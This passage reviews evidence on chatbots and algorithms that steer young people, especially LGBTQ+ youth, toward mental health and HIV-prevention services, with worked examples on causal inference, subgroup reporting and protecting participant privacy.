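Participants in workshops run by Poulsen and colleagues thought chatbots could guide people to mental health services. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 30, discussed and tested Mia, a chatbot first built for professionals in Australian youth services. Some wanted it to sort services by cost and location without tracking where they were. At least ten were already in treatment, so they knew more about finding care than many isolated teenagers do.

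Developers can also instruct an existing model to do this. Lissak and colleagues told one to look for supportive relatives, friends and community members, and to name specific local LGBTQ+ organizations. Those referrals can work only if the organizations exist and have someone available to answer.

MacPhee and Sgaier ask when AI could be "a bridge to care." Most of the users in Surgo's survey said AI had encouraged them to seek care, but that doesn't show how many received it. Suppose a chatbot recommends human help to 600 of 1,000 distressed users, and of those 600, 150 contact a service and 60 see someone. If 45 of the 1,000 would have seen someone anyway, the chatbot has led 15 more people to help.

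Nor can researchers simply count users who have a therapist, because many may have found one before they tried a chatbot.

The best outcome data come from HIV prevention in Brazil. Amanda Selfie, a chatbot with the persona of a Black transgender woman, encouraged gay and bisexual boys and transgender girls aged 15 to 19 to take PrEP, medication that prevents HIV. Shekarchi and colleagues report PrEP uptake of 25.1% through the chatbot, compared with 14.6% through other digital channels, though the chatbot reached fewer people. Peer educators were more efficient than the chatbot, and human support increased uptake among its users.

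These results suggest that a chatbot can help lead teenagers to a health service. They don't show that it caused all of the difference, because teenagers weren't randomly assigned to use it, and those who did may have been more interested in PrEP from the start. Starting a medication is also a clearer goal than finding someone to confide in.

Studies of other services do not show whether users went on to get help from a person. Twenty people aged 16 to 24 took part in a usability test of Tabatha-YYC, a chatbot guide to mental health resources. The test showed that users needed a clear route to a human when the chatbot could not help, but it does not show whether the chatbot got anyone into care. Roo had about 640,000 sessions in 2023, but Liem and colleagues do not report how many led to a live educator. They had removed the option to contact an educator from their own version because it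 could have affected the results of a larger trial.

Of 20 young people asked how far to automate Flourish, 19 preferred full or partial automation, and most wanted a program that could hand over to a human. Liem's participants wanted a trusted person, but they were answering a broader question. A teen may want a trusted person in their life and still prefer to start with a program when talking about suicide.

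AI can also strengthen human support without talking to anyone. In Los Angeles, researchers used an algorithm to choose which homeless young people would promote safer sex among their peers. Condomless anal sex fell more with this method than when researchers chose the most popular young people. The study included 713 people with an average age of 22, but it was not fully randomized and did not measure loneliness.

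Shekarchi and colleagues found no study that compared AI support for LGBTQ+ youth with support run by humans. Q Chat Space, where adults run live group chats for LGBTQ+ young people aged 13 to 19, could provide the human-run support for such a comparison. A trial could assign some teens to the group chats, some to a chatbot and some to a chatbot that introduces them to the group chats, then compare how many had someone to confide in after six months.

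### Reporting results by group

Amanda Selfie was most popular among transgender adolescents, but also among those with more schooling and lighter skin. A single figure for all users would not have shown these differences.

Researchers looking for such differences should choose the groups before seeing any results and recruit enough people from each. They should report how many people in each group started and finished, the benefits and harms for each group with margins of error, and how many participants did not state their identity. They should also test directly whether the effect differs between groups. A significant benefit among white teens and a nonsignificant one among Black teens may only mean that the study included fewer Black teens.

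A British trial tested Purrble, a robot that helps people manage their emotions, with 153 LGBTQ+ young people who had thought about harming themselves. More than half were transgender or gender diverse, and the researchers balanced gender identity between the trial's two groups. The robot reduced anxiety, depression and difficulties with managing emotions, but it did not significantly reduce self-harm. Its main benefit did not differ significantly by gender identity.

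Even this trial could have missed a substantial difference in benefit between gender identity groups. Dividing its 153 participants by treatment and gender identity leaves about 38 in each of four groups. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of many psychological treatments.

In an evaluation of Alongside, a school wellness program that includes a chatbot, distress fell more among LGBTQ+ students than among others who had started with high distress. But only 11 of the 61 users were LGBTQ+, and the evaluation had no comparison group, so the program may not have caused the difference. The program also included lessons, so any benefit might not have come from the chatbot.

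A trial can completely miss harm to teens who don't disclose their identities. Suppose it includes 100 LGBTQ+ teens, 40 of whom don't say so because they are not out. The chatbot raises well-being by 10 points for the 60 who are out and lowers it by 5 for the other 40. The researchers report a gain of 10 points for LGBTQ+ teens, but the true average is 4. If the trial also includes 900 straight teens who gain 10 points each, the 40 who were harmed are counted as straight and lower that group's average only to about 9.4.

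Researchers can make disclosure safer by letting participants use pseudonyms, answer in private and change their answers later. For the Roo study, an ethics board waived parental consent because asking a parent could have put LGBTQ+ minors at risk. Publishing detailed results can also identify participants. If a school reported separate figures for its only transgender student, classmates could work out whose they were. Researchers can avoid this by combining results from several schools, though they may then not be able to tell whether the service failed students at one of them.
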